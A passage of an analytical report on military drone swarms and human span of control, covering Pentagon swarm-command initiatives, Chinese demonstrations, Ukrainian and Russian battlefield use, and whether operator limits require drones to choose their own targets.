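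Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google got further in the contest but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. A spokesperson later said Google had decided "not to pursue a bid", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. That seems inconsistent with the account of Bloomberg's sources, who say the Pentagon had already accepted a bid from the company.

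Some defence officials wanted limits like OpenAI's for everyone. Manson reports that several people involved thought generative AI should translate commands but not control how drones behave. The limit makes sense, since a translation error that people can read and correct is less dangerous than an error in a drone's flight or aim. But software that translates "threat" into "any vessel over ten metres long" helps determine what the swarm will react to, even if another company's program controls the response.

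The limits may also be hard to enforce. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the two bids used its open-source technology and that it would ensure any use followed its policies. But a contractor can normally run an open model on its own computers, where the model's maker can't see what it does. So the Pentagon and its contractors would have to keep translation separate from targeting, and outsiders couldn't easily check whether they had.

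### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use these systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a branch such as the Army. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. An undated DIU page, *Autonomous Warfare*, instead mentions a "sub-unified" command, a lower-level one that would normally sit inside an existing command.

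A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the new command's first working capability, and the Pentagon plans to nominate its commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026) explains in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available if legislation doesn't come. Parts of the plan could therefore go ahead without a new law, though perhaps not the full command that Hegseth described.

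The part about careers may be the most relevant to the span of control. Hegseth wants every military department to create new job categories for specialists in autonomous warfare. The Orchestrator challenge, as Breaking Defense describes it, has nearly the opposite aim of letting an ordinary service member with no special training command a group of vehicles in plain English. The two can coexist if specialists prepare the missions and set the limits while other troops give orders during them. But both commanders at Fort Campbell struggled when their system failed, despite years of experience with it. A simple interface may reduce the training needed to launch a swarm, but not the training needed to recognise that something has gone wrong with it.

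### Is the operator "at the center"?

Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and Project Agincourt's chief operating officer, says the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Colby Adcock, the head of the private company Scout AI, similarly told NextGen Defense that its orchestrator "keeps the human at the center". Scout AI's product checks mission plans, gives each vehicle a role, follows its progress, changes its tasks as needed, and writes a report for the commander afterwards.

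Under the Pentagon's requirements, the operator still states the desired effect, timing, priorities and constraints. According to another NextGen Defense report, the vehicles must stay within limits the operator has clearly defined. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in DIU's announcement that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. That standard is stricter than anything the teams at Fort Campbell had to meet.

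The software handles most of the steps between the order and the result, including choosing the vehicles, dividing the work, planning the routes and revising the plan when something changes. This arguably helps the operator make the decisions that matter, because someone who no longer has to place waypoints for twenty boats has more time to look closely at the vessel they may be about to attack. But the time saved could also be used to supervise another twenty boats. The announcement doesn't specify which decisions must stay with a person or require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon's separate policy on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment over the use of force, which need not mean approval of every strike.

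Lost connections are the hardest case for Strasiser's claim. DIU's guidance requires the software to keep working when contact is intermittent and to show operators honestly what they can reach and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". That would have helped the Fort Campbell commanders who kept sending out vehicles based on old positions, but it doesn't restore the operator's control. Suppose twenty boats are guarding Line Bravo when jamming cuts the link for ten minutes, and three minutes in, a fishing boat crosses the line. A good display will show the operator that the boats are out of contact. Whether they follow the fishing boat or fire on it will depend on the instructions they received before the link failed, and the operator won't find out which they did until the link returns seven minutes later.

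## What has China shown?

Chinese institutes and companies have publicised some of the largest drone swarms ever flown, and in January 2026 state television reported that one soldier can control more than 200 drones. Most of the figures come from the organisations that built the drones. The table separates the numbers they gave from what outsiders could see.

| Demonstration | Drones claimed | What outsiders could see | What the operator did |
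|---|---|---|---|
| CETC record flights, 2017 | 119, then 200 | Launches and formations | Unclear |
| CETC truck launch, 2020 | 48 per truck | At most 11 in formation, mock targets | Directed movements on a tablet |
| Zhejiang University, 2022 | 10 | The flight and the method behind it | Probably chose destinations |
| Military university test, aired January 2026 | More than 200 | State television's account | Unclear, perhaps assigned tasks |
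| Atlas, March 2026 | Up to 96 | Launches and a strike on one target | Worked at a console, approval unclear |

### Records in open sky

The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) set the early records. In November 2016 it announced a formation of 67 small fixed-wing drones that coordinated over a network with no central node. The Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* notes that footage in media reports of such a swarm hunting and dive-bombing a target was computer-generated.

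In June 2017 CETC flew 119 drones, beating the 103 in the American Perdix test. *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* (Feng, 2017) describes huge rubber bands launching them one at a time. The drones then flew in formation, according to CGTN's *China launches world-record swarm of 119 drones* (2017).

The next flight had 200 drones. Janes and the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* date it to November 2017, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2018) also puts the record of 200 in 2017. Yicai Global reported the record in May 2018, which is probably why the flight is sometimes listed as a separate one from that year.

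CETC claimed a number of drones flown but didn't say how many a person directed. An operator may have ordered a formation that the drones kept by themselves, or each drone may have followed a route loaded before take-off, as in a light show.

### A truck with 48 tubes

In September 2020 a CETC institute launched drones from helicopters and from a truck carrying 48 launch tubes. CETC released footage on 13 October, according to Tate (2020). The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* reports, despite its headline, that the video showed no more than 11 drones in formation, fewer than the truck's 48 tubes.

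The video also showed a person directing the drones' movements on a tablet, and camera views closing in on mock targets. It doesn't make clear whether the same person picked the targets.

Accounts of the system's readiness conflicted. Janes cited a Chinese military magazine's prediction that it would soon enter service. A military insider told the South China Morning Post that the technology was still at an early stage, that jamming threatened its communications, and that its artificial intelligence reacted too slowly. In May 2021 state television reported that CETC had tested another launcher, for up to 200 drones. According to *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), an air force colonel called this an important step towards a "true swarm", which suggests that the colonel didn't think China had one yet.

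### Ten drones in a bamboo forest

In 2022 a team from Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or a central computer. No swarm had flown successfully in such an unstructured outdoor environment before, Enrica Soria, a Swiss-based roboticist who was not involved, said in an AFP report carried by ScienceAlert. Earlier swarms had flown in the open, or with the positions of obstacles programmed in. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) had already described ten drones that coordinated without a central computer, but they needed satellite positions.

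Two earlier papers by the Zhejiang team explain the approach. In the system that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning for Multicopter Swarms*, describe, each drone maps its surroundings with its own camera, plans a path only for itself, and broadcasts that path to the others. It treats their paths as obstacles to avoid, and looks for the path with the lowest cost:

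cost = control effort + flight time + penalties

The penalties apply when a path would exceed the drone's limits on speed or acceleration, or pass too close to an obstacle or another drone. Each part has a weight, so that avoiding a collision counts for much more than arriving early. The penalty for approaching another drone is zero beyond a safe distance. Within it, the penalty rises with

(safe distance² − actual distance²)³

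If the safe distance is one metre, the penalty for passing 50 centimetres from a neighbouring drone at the same height is about 60 times the penalty for passing at 90 centimetres. Another penalty keeps even spacing between the points where the software checks the path, because uneven gaps could make it miss a thin obstacle such as a bamboo stem.

The Zhejiang planner adjusts timing as well as direction. When several drones need to pass through one gap, it can slow the later ones down, whereas a planner that can only change routes makes them fly detours while they wait.

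In simulations with eight drones and 100 obstacles, planning took less than a thousandth of a second on a desktop processor. The work for each drone grows at most in proportion to the size of the group. In a swarm of 200, each drone would compare its path with 199 others, while a central planner checking every pair would make 19,900 comparisons. A drone can also skip any path too far away to matter.

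Without satellite positioning, each drone's estimate of its own position drifts. The drones correct this by spotting one another with their cameras and comparing what they see with the positions their neighbours report. They still need to exchange paths by radio, but *EGO-Swarm* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier version, which was designed for an unreliable network.

Navigating without outside help matters more for war than an extra hundred drones in open sky, because an enemy can jam both satellite signals and the link to the operator. A swarm that navigates by itself can keep moving through a forest when it loses both, and the operator only has to set a destination. In one of the Zhejiang tests, the drones followed a person, but they did not have to recognise or attack an enemy. The 2021 version also left out moving obstacles such as people and vehicles. Soria thought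 the drones would need tests in places like cities before real use.

### One soldier and more than 200 drones

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster, CCTV, aired details of a test by the National University of Defence Technology, which is part of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA says one soldier can control a swarm of more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). NDTV adds that such drones could divide reconnaissance and other tasks among themselves.

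According to a report that 3DTested reposted from another outlet, each launch vehicle can carry 48 drones, so launching more than 200 would take at least five vehicles, or time to reload. The report also says the drones can keep cooperating after they lose contact with the operator.

The figure of 200 is believable, since the exercise at Fort Campbell showed that one person can give orders to more than a hundred vehicles if colleagues help plan the mission and deal with faults. If the Chinese drones divide the work among themselves, the soldier probably assigned tasks or areas to groups. That would not mean the soldier also approved targets, and nobody can approve a new target after the link fails. Without data on the soldier's workload, errors and support crew, the figure is better evidence of how many drones can receive an order than of how many a person can supervise well.

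### Atlas finds a command vehicle

On 25 March 2026 CCTV broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas, a CETC swarm system with launch, command and support vehicles. According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), Atlas identified which of three similar-looking targets represented a command vehicle and launched a swarm, which struck it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, says in the film that the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and will next "carry out an autonomous strike".

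CCTV's shot list includes drones leaving the truck, an operator at work and a drone hitting the target, and ends with an animation of the swarm. The film is therefore much better evidence of the launch and the strike than of nearly 100 drones manoeuvring in a dense formation. The truck releases one drone every three seconds, so emptying its 48 tubes takes almost two and a half minutes.

CCTV says a single operator can control up to 96 drones. EurAsian Times (2026) gives 96 as the capacity of the command vehicle, which might hold several people. Since 96 is exactly two truckloads, the figure may describe the equipment rather than a measured limit on what one operator can control. State television compared the arrangement to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. A person could move all the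 kites together that way, but would have trouble steering any one of them separately.

Zhang's commentary doesn't make clear whether the Atlas operator approved the target after the software found it or only watched.

Army Recognition considers the test more meaningful than an exhibition display because it covered the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike. That is reasonable, but one correct choice among three targets is weak evidence of accuracy. A system that guessed would be right a third of the time, and if a crew filmed three attempts and broadcast the best one, it would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Nothing suggests that Atlas guesses, but the crew could have made this film even if Atlas often chose the wrong target.

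### Drones that carry drones

China is also developing aircraft to carry swarms closer to their targets. *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV 'mothership'* (Murray and Dominguez) describes an early example that takes off vertically and is meant to release smaller drones for reconnaissance and attack. The Jiutian, a much larger uncrewed jet built by state-owned AVIC, first flew in December 2025. Chinese media had promoted it as a swarm carrier, but a first flight mainly tests whether an aircraft can fly safely.

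A carrier extends a swarm's range but does not help anyone make decisions. If it releases the swarm far from the operator, the radio link may also be easier to lose, so the instructions people give before launch matter more.

### Central command and broken links

Some Chinese military writers want many more drones but still want people to command them. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute describes PLA theorists who argue that cheap swarms could partly replace expensive precision weapons, but who consider people critical for command, planning and emergencies. Other PLA writers ask how much autonomy the armed forces will allow.

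The PLA's centralised command is one reason to expect people to keep control, though it slows decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, think drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

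The party's caution might lead headquarters to insist on approving every strike, which would limit how fast a swarm could attack. Or it might lead headquarters to trust software with fixed settings more than a young officer who improvises. Senior people would then decide what the swarm was for, but nobody near the fighting could change its behaviour.

Jamming makes it hard to rely on human approval, since a swarm that waits for it may wait indefinitely. SOFX describes a Chinese swarm algorithm designed to cope with lost communications, though its developers had not yet verified it in real flight. A summary of CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for urban warfare that could strike with minimal human oversight. This research shows what Chinese engineers are trying to build, but it doesn't establish which rules a Chinese commander would have to follow.

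### What China calls unacceptable

China set out an official position in a 2022 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It gives unacceptable weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill or injure regardless of the conditions, situation or target;
- they learn by themselves and develop abilities beyond what people expect.

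If a weapon must meet all five criteria, as the wording suggests, the definition covers almost nothing an army would want to buy. Atlas would fall outside it if its operator had a working abort button, even if software chose every target. A swarm that lost its link and could no longer be stopped would also fall outside it, provided the swarm attacked only tanks or did not learn during the mission. The laws of war already forbid weapons that strike regardless of the target, so a ban on these terms would add little.

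The same paper sets a stricter standard for acceptable weapons, which must always remain under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. A jammed swarm that attacks only tanks would not meet that standard either, so it would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

### What a staged test can prove

The public record indicates that Chinese engineers can launch large groups of small drones, keep them apart in flight, and hit a target on a test range. The Zhejiang research is the strongest evidence of the underlying technology because the team published its methods. The military films do not show how many attempts failed, who was working off camera, or what happens when an enemy interferes. Ditter warns that China's capacity to manufacture drones does not establish what the PLA can do with them. China is also learning secondhand from the war in Ukraine, which it is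 studying more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026).

*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) recounts a CETC article's warning that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature, but says work remains on mixed swarms under jamming, small targets in cluttered surroundings, and tactics against an adapting opponent. It also complains of hype and duplicated projects, and calls for more realistic drills. CETC would benefit from more research funding, but a manufacturer's admissions about its own field still deserve more weight than its records.

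CETC had announced a more demanding test in 2018, a contest whose rules, according to Huanqiu, required swarms to fly without satellite navigation or human intervention from take-off to landing. One event sent them through four randomly placed gates. Another required them to tell real targets from decoys, and took away points for hitting a decoy. One filmed strike can't establish an error rate for Atlas, but repeated runs under rules like these would, if every result were published.

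## What do swarms look like in the war in Ukraine?

Ukrainian units have used small groups of coordinated drones in combat since 2024, under radio jamming and enemy fire. A typical group has three drones, and the largest publicly reported in combat had eight. Most strike drones in the war still have their own pilot.

### A pilot for every drone

The pilot of a first-person-view drone wears goggles that show its camera feed and steers by hand until the drone hits something, so nobody can fly two at once. Ukraine's armed forces also organise their records around crews. In January 2026 the defence minister announced Mission Control, a system where each crew enters its type of drone, launch point, route and task, according to ArmyInform's *This is a revolutionary project* (2026).

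The weak point is the radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that the drone can't receive the pilot's commands or the pilot loses the video feed. Defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link often fails just as the drone reaches its target.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by unspooling a thin glass fibre that carries their video and commands. Each of these fibre-optic drones still has its own pilot. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*.

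Another answer to jamming is software that lets the drone carry on alone. The software may only steer the last stretch towards a target the pilot has already picked, or it may find the target too. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, lists getting past jamming and relying less on human operators as separate benefits of such software. Jamming would be a reason to move decisions on board even in an army with a pilot for every drone, because a drone that has lost its link must act for itself. But onboard decisions aren't the only solution, since the National Guard's cables get around jamming and leave the pilot in charge.

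### Swarmer's three-drone attacks

Swarmer, a Ukrainian start-up, makes the best-documented swarm software in the war. The Wall Street Journal published the first detailed account of its combat use in September 2025, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces long extracts. Its reporters interviewed Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, and a senior Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software. Analysts told the Journal that this was the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

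In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. The operator marks the area to search and gives the command to attack. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the bombers coordinate the order and timing of their drops between themselves. If one drone runs low on battery, Kupriienko said, the others adapt.

It isn't clear when the operator gives that command. The newspaper writes that the operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted", which could be a standing order issued before take-off. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, the operator orders the attack once the drones have found a target. If the operator orders the attack after seeing the trench on a screen, a person has made the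 engagement decision, but if the order came first, it was software that identified the target as a Russian trench.

The numbers come from people with different reasons to know and different reasons to exaggerate:

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| 3 drones in a usual mission | The officer, about the officer's own unit |
| More than 100 uses | The officer, about the same unit |
| 8 drones, the most in combat | The officer, about other units |
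| 25 drones, the most in a test | Swarmer's chief executive |
| 100 drones in a planned test | Swarmer |

The software also cuts the crew for a three-drone mission from nine people to three, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms*. That is a large saving for an army short of soldiers, though it still leaves one person per drone, the ratio swarms are supposed to improve on. If three people could run eight drones, each would handle nearly three, but no public account gives the crew size for the larger groups.

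Some of Swarmer's claims go well beyond the automation the officer described, which was limited to the timing and order of the bombs. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that linked drones can exchange targets, choose the right payload and confirm the damage. The article adds that future operations may need only regular soldiers who can outline a mission, not trained pilots.

The mission totals are even harder to interpret. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports more than 10,000 missions using the technology, and the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor later repeated a figure of more than 100,000 since April 2024. Neither figure shows how many missions involved several drones working together. A total that includes single drones running Swarmer's software would be strong evidence that the software works at the front but would provide almost no evidence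 about swarms.

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, seems to contradict this account. He said in July 2026 that swarming software exists "but it is not combat proven yet", as Rozouvan reports in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*. Pavlenko defined swarming as drones striking a target together "without operator involvement". In Swarmer's missions, an operator sets the area and orders the attack, so they may not count under that definition, however well they work. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) uses a looser definition and says Swarmer's system shows elements of real swarm behaviour, but stresses that its combat groups remain small.

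### Supply flights with one operator

In November 2026 the Defence Ministry described a different kind of group control, which it is working to expand with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) explains that the operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates a route for each drone so that none collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator sees them all in one interface, can switch between them with a click, and flies each by hand only in the last minutes.

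The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, was among the first units to use this system regularly for supplies. The ministry says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month.

Staggering the take-offs keeps two drones from needing the operator at the same moment. For example, if each flight takes 15 minutes out and 15 minutes back, a pilot who steers one drone the whole way makes two deliveries an hour, ignoring loading time. If group control lets the operator steer only the last three minutes of the outward leg, a drone can leave every three minutes and need steering just as the operator finishes with the previous one. That allows 20 deliveries an hour, ten times as many, with ten drones in the air.

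Those figures are invented, but they suggest that the method could easily double deliveries, and that something other than the operator's time probably limited the battalion. It may have had too few drones or too few people to load them. The ministry doesn't say how many drones one operator handled, how many deliveries the battalion made before, or whether it also received more aircraft, which would explain some of the increase. InternetUA reports that a regional recruitment office later repeated the figure and added that the method means less work for operators, but an office trying to recruit soldiers is hardly an independent source.

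It is also debatable whether these drones form a swarm. Software coordinates their routes and one person assigns tasks to the group, but the ministry does not describe the drones dividing up the work or covering for one that crashes.

### Why supplies are easier than strikes

The ministry's system started with carrying cargo, but supplies did not come first everywhere. Swarmer's users started with laying mines, and they were bombing trenches more than a year before the ministry's announcement. In both cargo delivery and mine-laying, the drone goes to a place that a person has chosen. A mine can kill someone later, but the drone that lays it doesn't have to recognise anyone.

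A supply drone flies to a position held by its own side, where soldiers can report whether the parcel arrived. If the software makes a mistake, they may lose ammunition or a drone, but the software hasn't attacked the wrong people. Crews can also fly similar routes repeatedly and learn where the jamming is worst.

Timing is also more forgiving for deliveries than for attacks. Soldiers in a trench don't need six parcels to arrive at once, and would probably prefer them spaced out. An attack often works better if the drones arrive together, before the defenders can react, but then several drones reach the difficult last minutes of flight at the same time, and one operator cannot steer them all by hand. The commander can spread the attack out, add pilots, or let software handle the final approach. Only software preserves the surprise without requiring more pilots.

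The price of a good radio and navigation computer is also easier to justify on a cargo drone, which can return and use them for many flights, than on a drone that explodes on its target.

### Other Ukrainian groups

Swarmer has competitors. In October 2024, seven Ukrainian manufacturers showed swarm technology at trials that Brave1 helped organise, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Showcases Advanced Drone Swarm Technology, Video*. Far less is publicly known about what their products have done in combat.

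Ukraine has used large numbers of robots in single operations, with little sign that the robots coordinated with each other. Russian sources reported an assault near Lyman by 28 armed ground robots, some with grenade launchers and some built to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* in November 2026. Each robot could have had its own driver. The 117 drones that struck Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 were not a swarm either.

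### What Russia coordinates

Russia launches far more drones at once than Ukraine's swarm users do, but mostly as salvos. Militarnyi found no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, divide targets among themselves or reorganise after losses. Pavlenko told Rozouvan that the drones in such salvos don't arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives defenders time to react.

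Russian drones cooperate by relaying radio signals. In a mesh network, every radio can forward messages for the others, so a pilot can reach a drone far beyond the range of any single transmitter. Russian forces relied more on these networks after SpaceX blocked their unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. By April, drones with mesh radios were reaching Kyiv, Poltava and Odesa, according to *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones* (Levytska, 2026).

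Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre whose footage Russia released on 29 September. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser and radio specialist, worked out from the video that one jet-powered drone hit the building while another circled nearly three kilometres up, relaying the signal and filming. The two drones depended on each other, but a remote pilot could still see the target and steer. Coordinating two aircraft let a person keep control over a longer distance.

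The network can also reroute data when defenders shoot down a relay. Beskrestnov says the surviving drones could still pass on data with 80% of the group destroyed (Euromaidan Press, *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech*, 2025). This would only work if the survivors were within radio range of one another. Each extra relay can delay the video, which makes fast-moving targets harder to hit, according to the Ukrainian technology site Dev.ua. Russia has used relay chains against moving trains, which are easier to hit than cars because they can't leave the track.

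The V2U, a small Russian strike drone, went much further in replacing the pilot. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it is likely a fully autonomous weapon that Russia has used in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of recognising targets, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. In the field, the drones flew through areas without communications, selected targets and coordinated in groups by visual markings. They recognise these markings by camera and need no radio, so jamming can't break up the group, but nobody can call the drones back either. CSIS reports that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

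Russia has since put mesh radios in V2Us, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones*. Such radios can carry an operator's commands in real time, but these might only send back video or connect the drones to one another, so their presence doesn't establish that a person now approves the targets. The change is consistent with the earlier design having been a response to jamming more than to a shortage of pilots' attention. A better radio would not have helped if each pilot had too many drones to control.

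The Hermes Design Bureau made the boldest and least supported Russian claim about span of control in January 2025, when it said that its control station could run a "swarm" of unlimited size from a single remote control. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were already using such stations, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *ISW* (2025). Neither statement gives the number of drones anyone flew from one station.

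### Why the groups stay small

Swarmer's software usually runs three drones at once and has a maximum of eight. It is probably a coincidence that an operator can direct about the same number of vehicles one by one. The operator gives one area and one attack command whether there are three drones or eight, and a single trench may not need more than two bombers. Several other constraints would keep groups small even if the operator had unlimited attention.

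Radio spectrum limits how many piloted drones can fly close together. Each needs some spectrum for its commands and much more for its video, and nearby drones interfere with one another. Pavlenko said that Russia struggles to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at a time, though the published remarks give no reason. More pilots would not ease a shortage of spectrum, because each would need a video link. More autonomous drones can send less video, but they have to exchange data with each other. Kupriienko wants every drone in a swarm to have full information about all the others, with no leader, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. If every drone reported to every other one separately, three drones would send six messages per update and 25 would send 600. Broadcasting would cut that 600 to 25, plus the repeats needed to reach drones out of radio range. Militarnyi's *What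 is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* explains that this relaying uses extra power and that faults become harder to trace as the network grows.

Jamming has little to do with the operator's attention either, although it can add to the operator's work by making positions on the screen unreliable. Flying without GPS protects the drones from the jamming of satellite signals, but the Defence Ministry overstates this when it says it makes them "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. The same announcement says they depend on secure communications, which are harder to jam but can still be jammed. The operator needs a working link to fly the last minutes by hand.

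Without satellite navigation, a pilot who finds the way by looking for roads and rivers in the video has to keep watching it. Automatic navigation removes that burden, but each drone's estimate of its own position can be wrong. If two drones' estimates could each be off by up to 20 metres, the software has to plan for at least 40 metres between them to rule out a collision. A tight formation of a hundred drones therefore needs better sensors, or drones that correct their position estimates by detecting one another, as the Zhejiang team's do.

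The price of each drone limits the size of a swarm, however good the operator's interface is. Militarnyi's *Russians Supplied with Chinese Radio Modems for Geran-5 Kamikaze Drones* gives a price of $8,000 for the Chinese mesh radio in Russia's jet-powered drones. A hundred of those radios would cost $800,000, not including the drones themselves. An $8,000 radio may be reasonable for a few large drones flying to Kyiv, but it is hard to justify on a small one that will blow up in a trench.

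A swarm also needs people to prepare its drones for launch. OODA Loop's *The Robots Are Coming* (2024) describes a 2024 demonstration in which five Swarmer engineers took about 20 minutes to prepare five drones, which one former army officer then commanded by pressing a few buttons. At that pace, about 20 minutes of one person's work per drone, the same five engineers would need about six hours and 40 minutes to prepare a hundred. Soldiers with a finished product should be quicker than engineers with a prototype, but the preparation work still grows with the number of drones, even though it takes none of the operator's attention.

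Soldiers' trust is the limit most closely connected to attention, because operators who doubt the software spend time checking it. Doubt may be sensible at the front, where one software fault could lose every drone in the group. No public study has measured how much Ukrainian operators trust their swarms, and their trust can't be inferred from the number of drones they fly. The officer who usually flew three drones, although the company had tested 25, may have distrusted larger groups or may have had only three drones ready.

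## Does the limit on one operator make machine decisions necessary?

Advocates of autonomous swarms often go from what one operator can't do to what machines must do. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The side that attacks with more drones at once has a large advantage.
2. Trained operators are scarce.
3. Each operator can direct only a few drones.
4. Radio links between operators and drones often fail.
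5. Therefore drones must decide for themselves.

Each of the four premises is at least partly true, but the conclusion doesn't specify which decisions the drones must make. A drone makes a decision when it picks its own route around a hill as well as when it picks which of two trucks to blow up.

### Testing the premises

Extra drones help most when they arrive together and outnumber the defences. If a defender can shoot down 20 drones before reloading, ten of a group of 30 get through, but if the same 30 arrive ten at a time with long gaps, perhaps none do. *Stronger together* (The Economist, 2026) cites Russian military commentators who described 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones striking along a narrow front in March, followed by a rapid Ukrainian advance. But RUSI mentions evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and connects this to a lack of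 planning software, which suggests that larger numbers help only if somebody can organise them.

Operators are scarce in most NATO armies partly because those armies have trained so few. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Richard Drake writes that training takes three to four weeks and doubts that NATO countries could train enough people for thousands of drones. Ukraine has trained many more people than most countries. In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) describe a five-week first course for drone pilots and report that three volunteer organisations have trained over 250,000 people since 2022. That total includes engineers, navigators and others, which may partly explain why the RUSI figure for people trained in Ukraine last year is only 5,000. Russia wants 1.5 million operators by 2030.

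Skilled operators are harder to produce. Experts whom Matlack and Gill interviewed in Ukraine commonly attributed up to 80% of a mission's success to the pilot. If that estimate is even roughly right, an army can't replace its veterans with the same number of beginners.

The limit of a few drones per operator applies to drones that need individual orders. One person can send out far more with group commands, as the exercise at Fort Campbell showed.

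Links fail, but jamming affects a pilot with one drone just as it affects a commander with many. A drone that loses its link could fly home, circle, continue towards a target that a person has approved, or look for a new one, and only the last requires software to choose a target. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, an account of a three-week experiment, gives blocked signals as a reason for AI-powered swarms and then explains that more data will make a swarm better at identifying objects. A drone could use that ability to keep following an approved target or to choose another, and jamming alone doesn't determine which it should do.

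### Flying and choosing targets are different jobs

An operator's limited attention is a direct reason to automate movement and coordination. Steering takes attention throughout a flight, while an attack drone usually requires only one decision about whether to attack. Software that flies the drones therefore removes most of the operator's work and can leave that decision to a person.

A demonstration by Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones at Camp Blanding, shows how one operator can choose the target for more drones than one person could steer. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, an operator on a Maryland farm selected five spots on the camera image of an old British tank and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk bombs.

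In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop swarm software, also describe an operator who confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They argue that units can't operate at the speed and scale of modern war without coordination software. Developers have a commercial reason to reassure buyers about human control, but their product could not work as they describe if limited attention ruled out human approval in general.

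Software also chooses targets when the operator's attention isn't the problem. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose its target using a map that a person had drawn. An operator can easily attend to one drone, so the reason for letting it choose must be something else, such as jamming or speed.

An operator's attention limits target choice when many drones find targets at the same moment. Even then, software has to choose only if nobody could have picked the targets before launch, the drones can't wait for the operator to handle them one at a time, and no other people can help. Whether those conditions hold depends on the attack.

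### A pilot for each of 117 drones

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with small drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* says 117 drones attacked four airfields simultaneously. Tyshchenko (2025), *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia*, quotes President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying that "the corresponding number of drone operators" took part. The Hill's *What to know about Ukraine’s stunning ‘Operation Spider Web’* also reports that each drone had its own operator in Ukraine, but it too relies on Zelenskyy.

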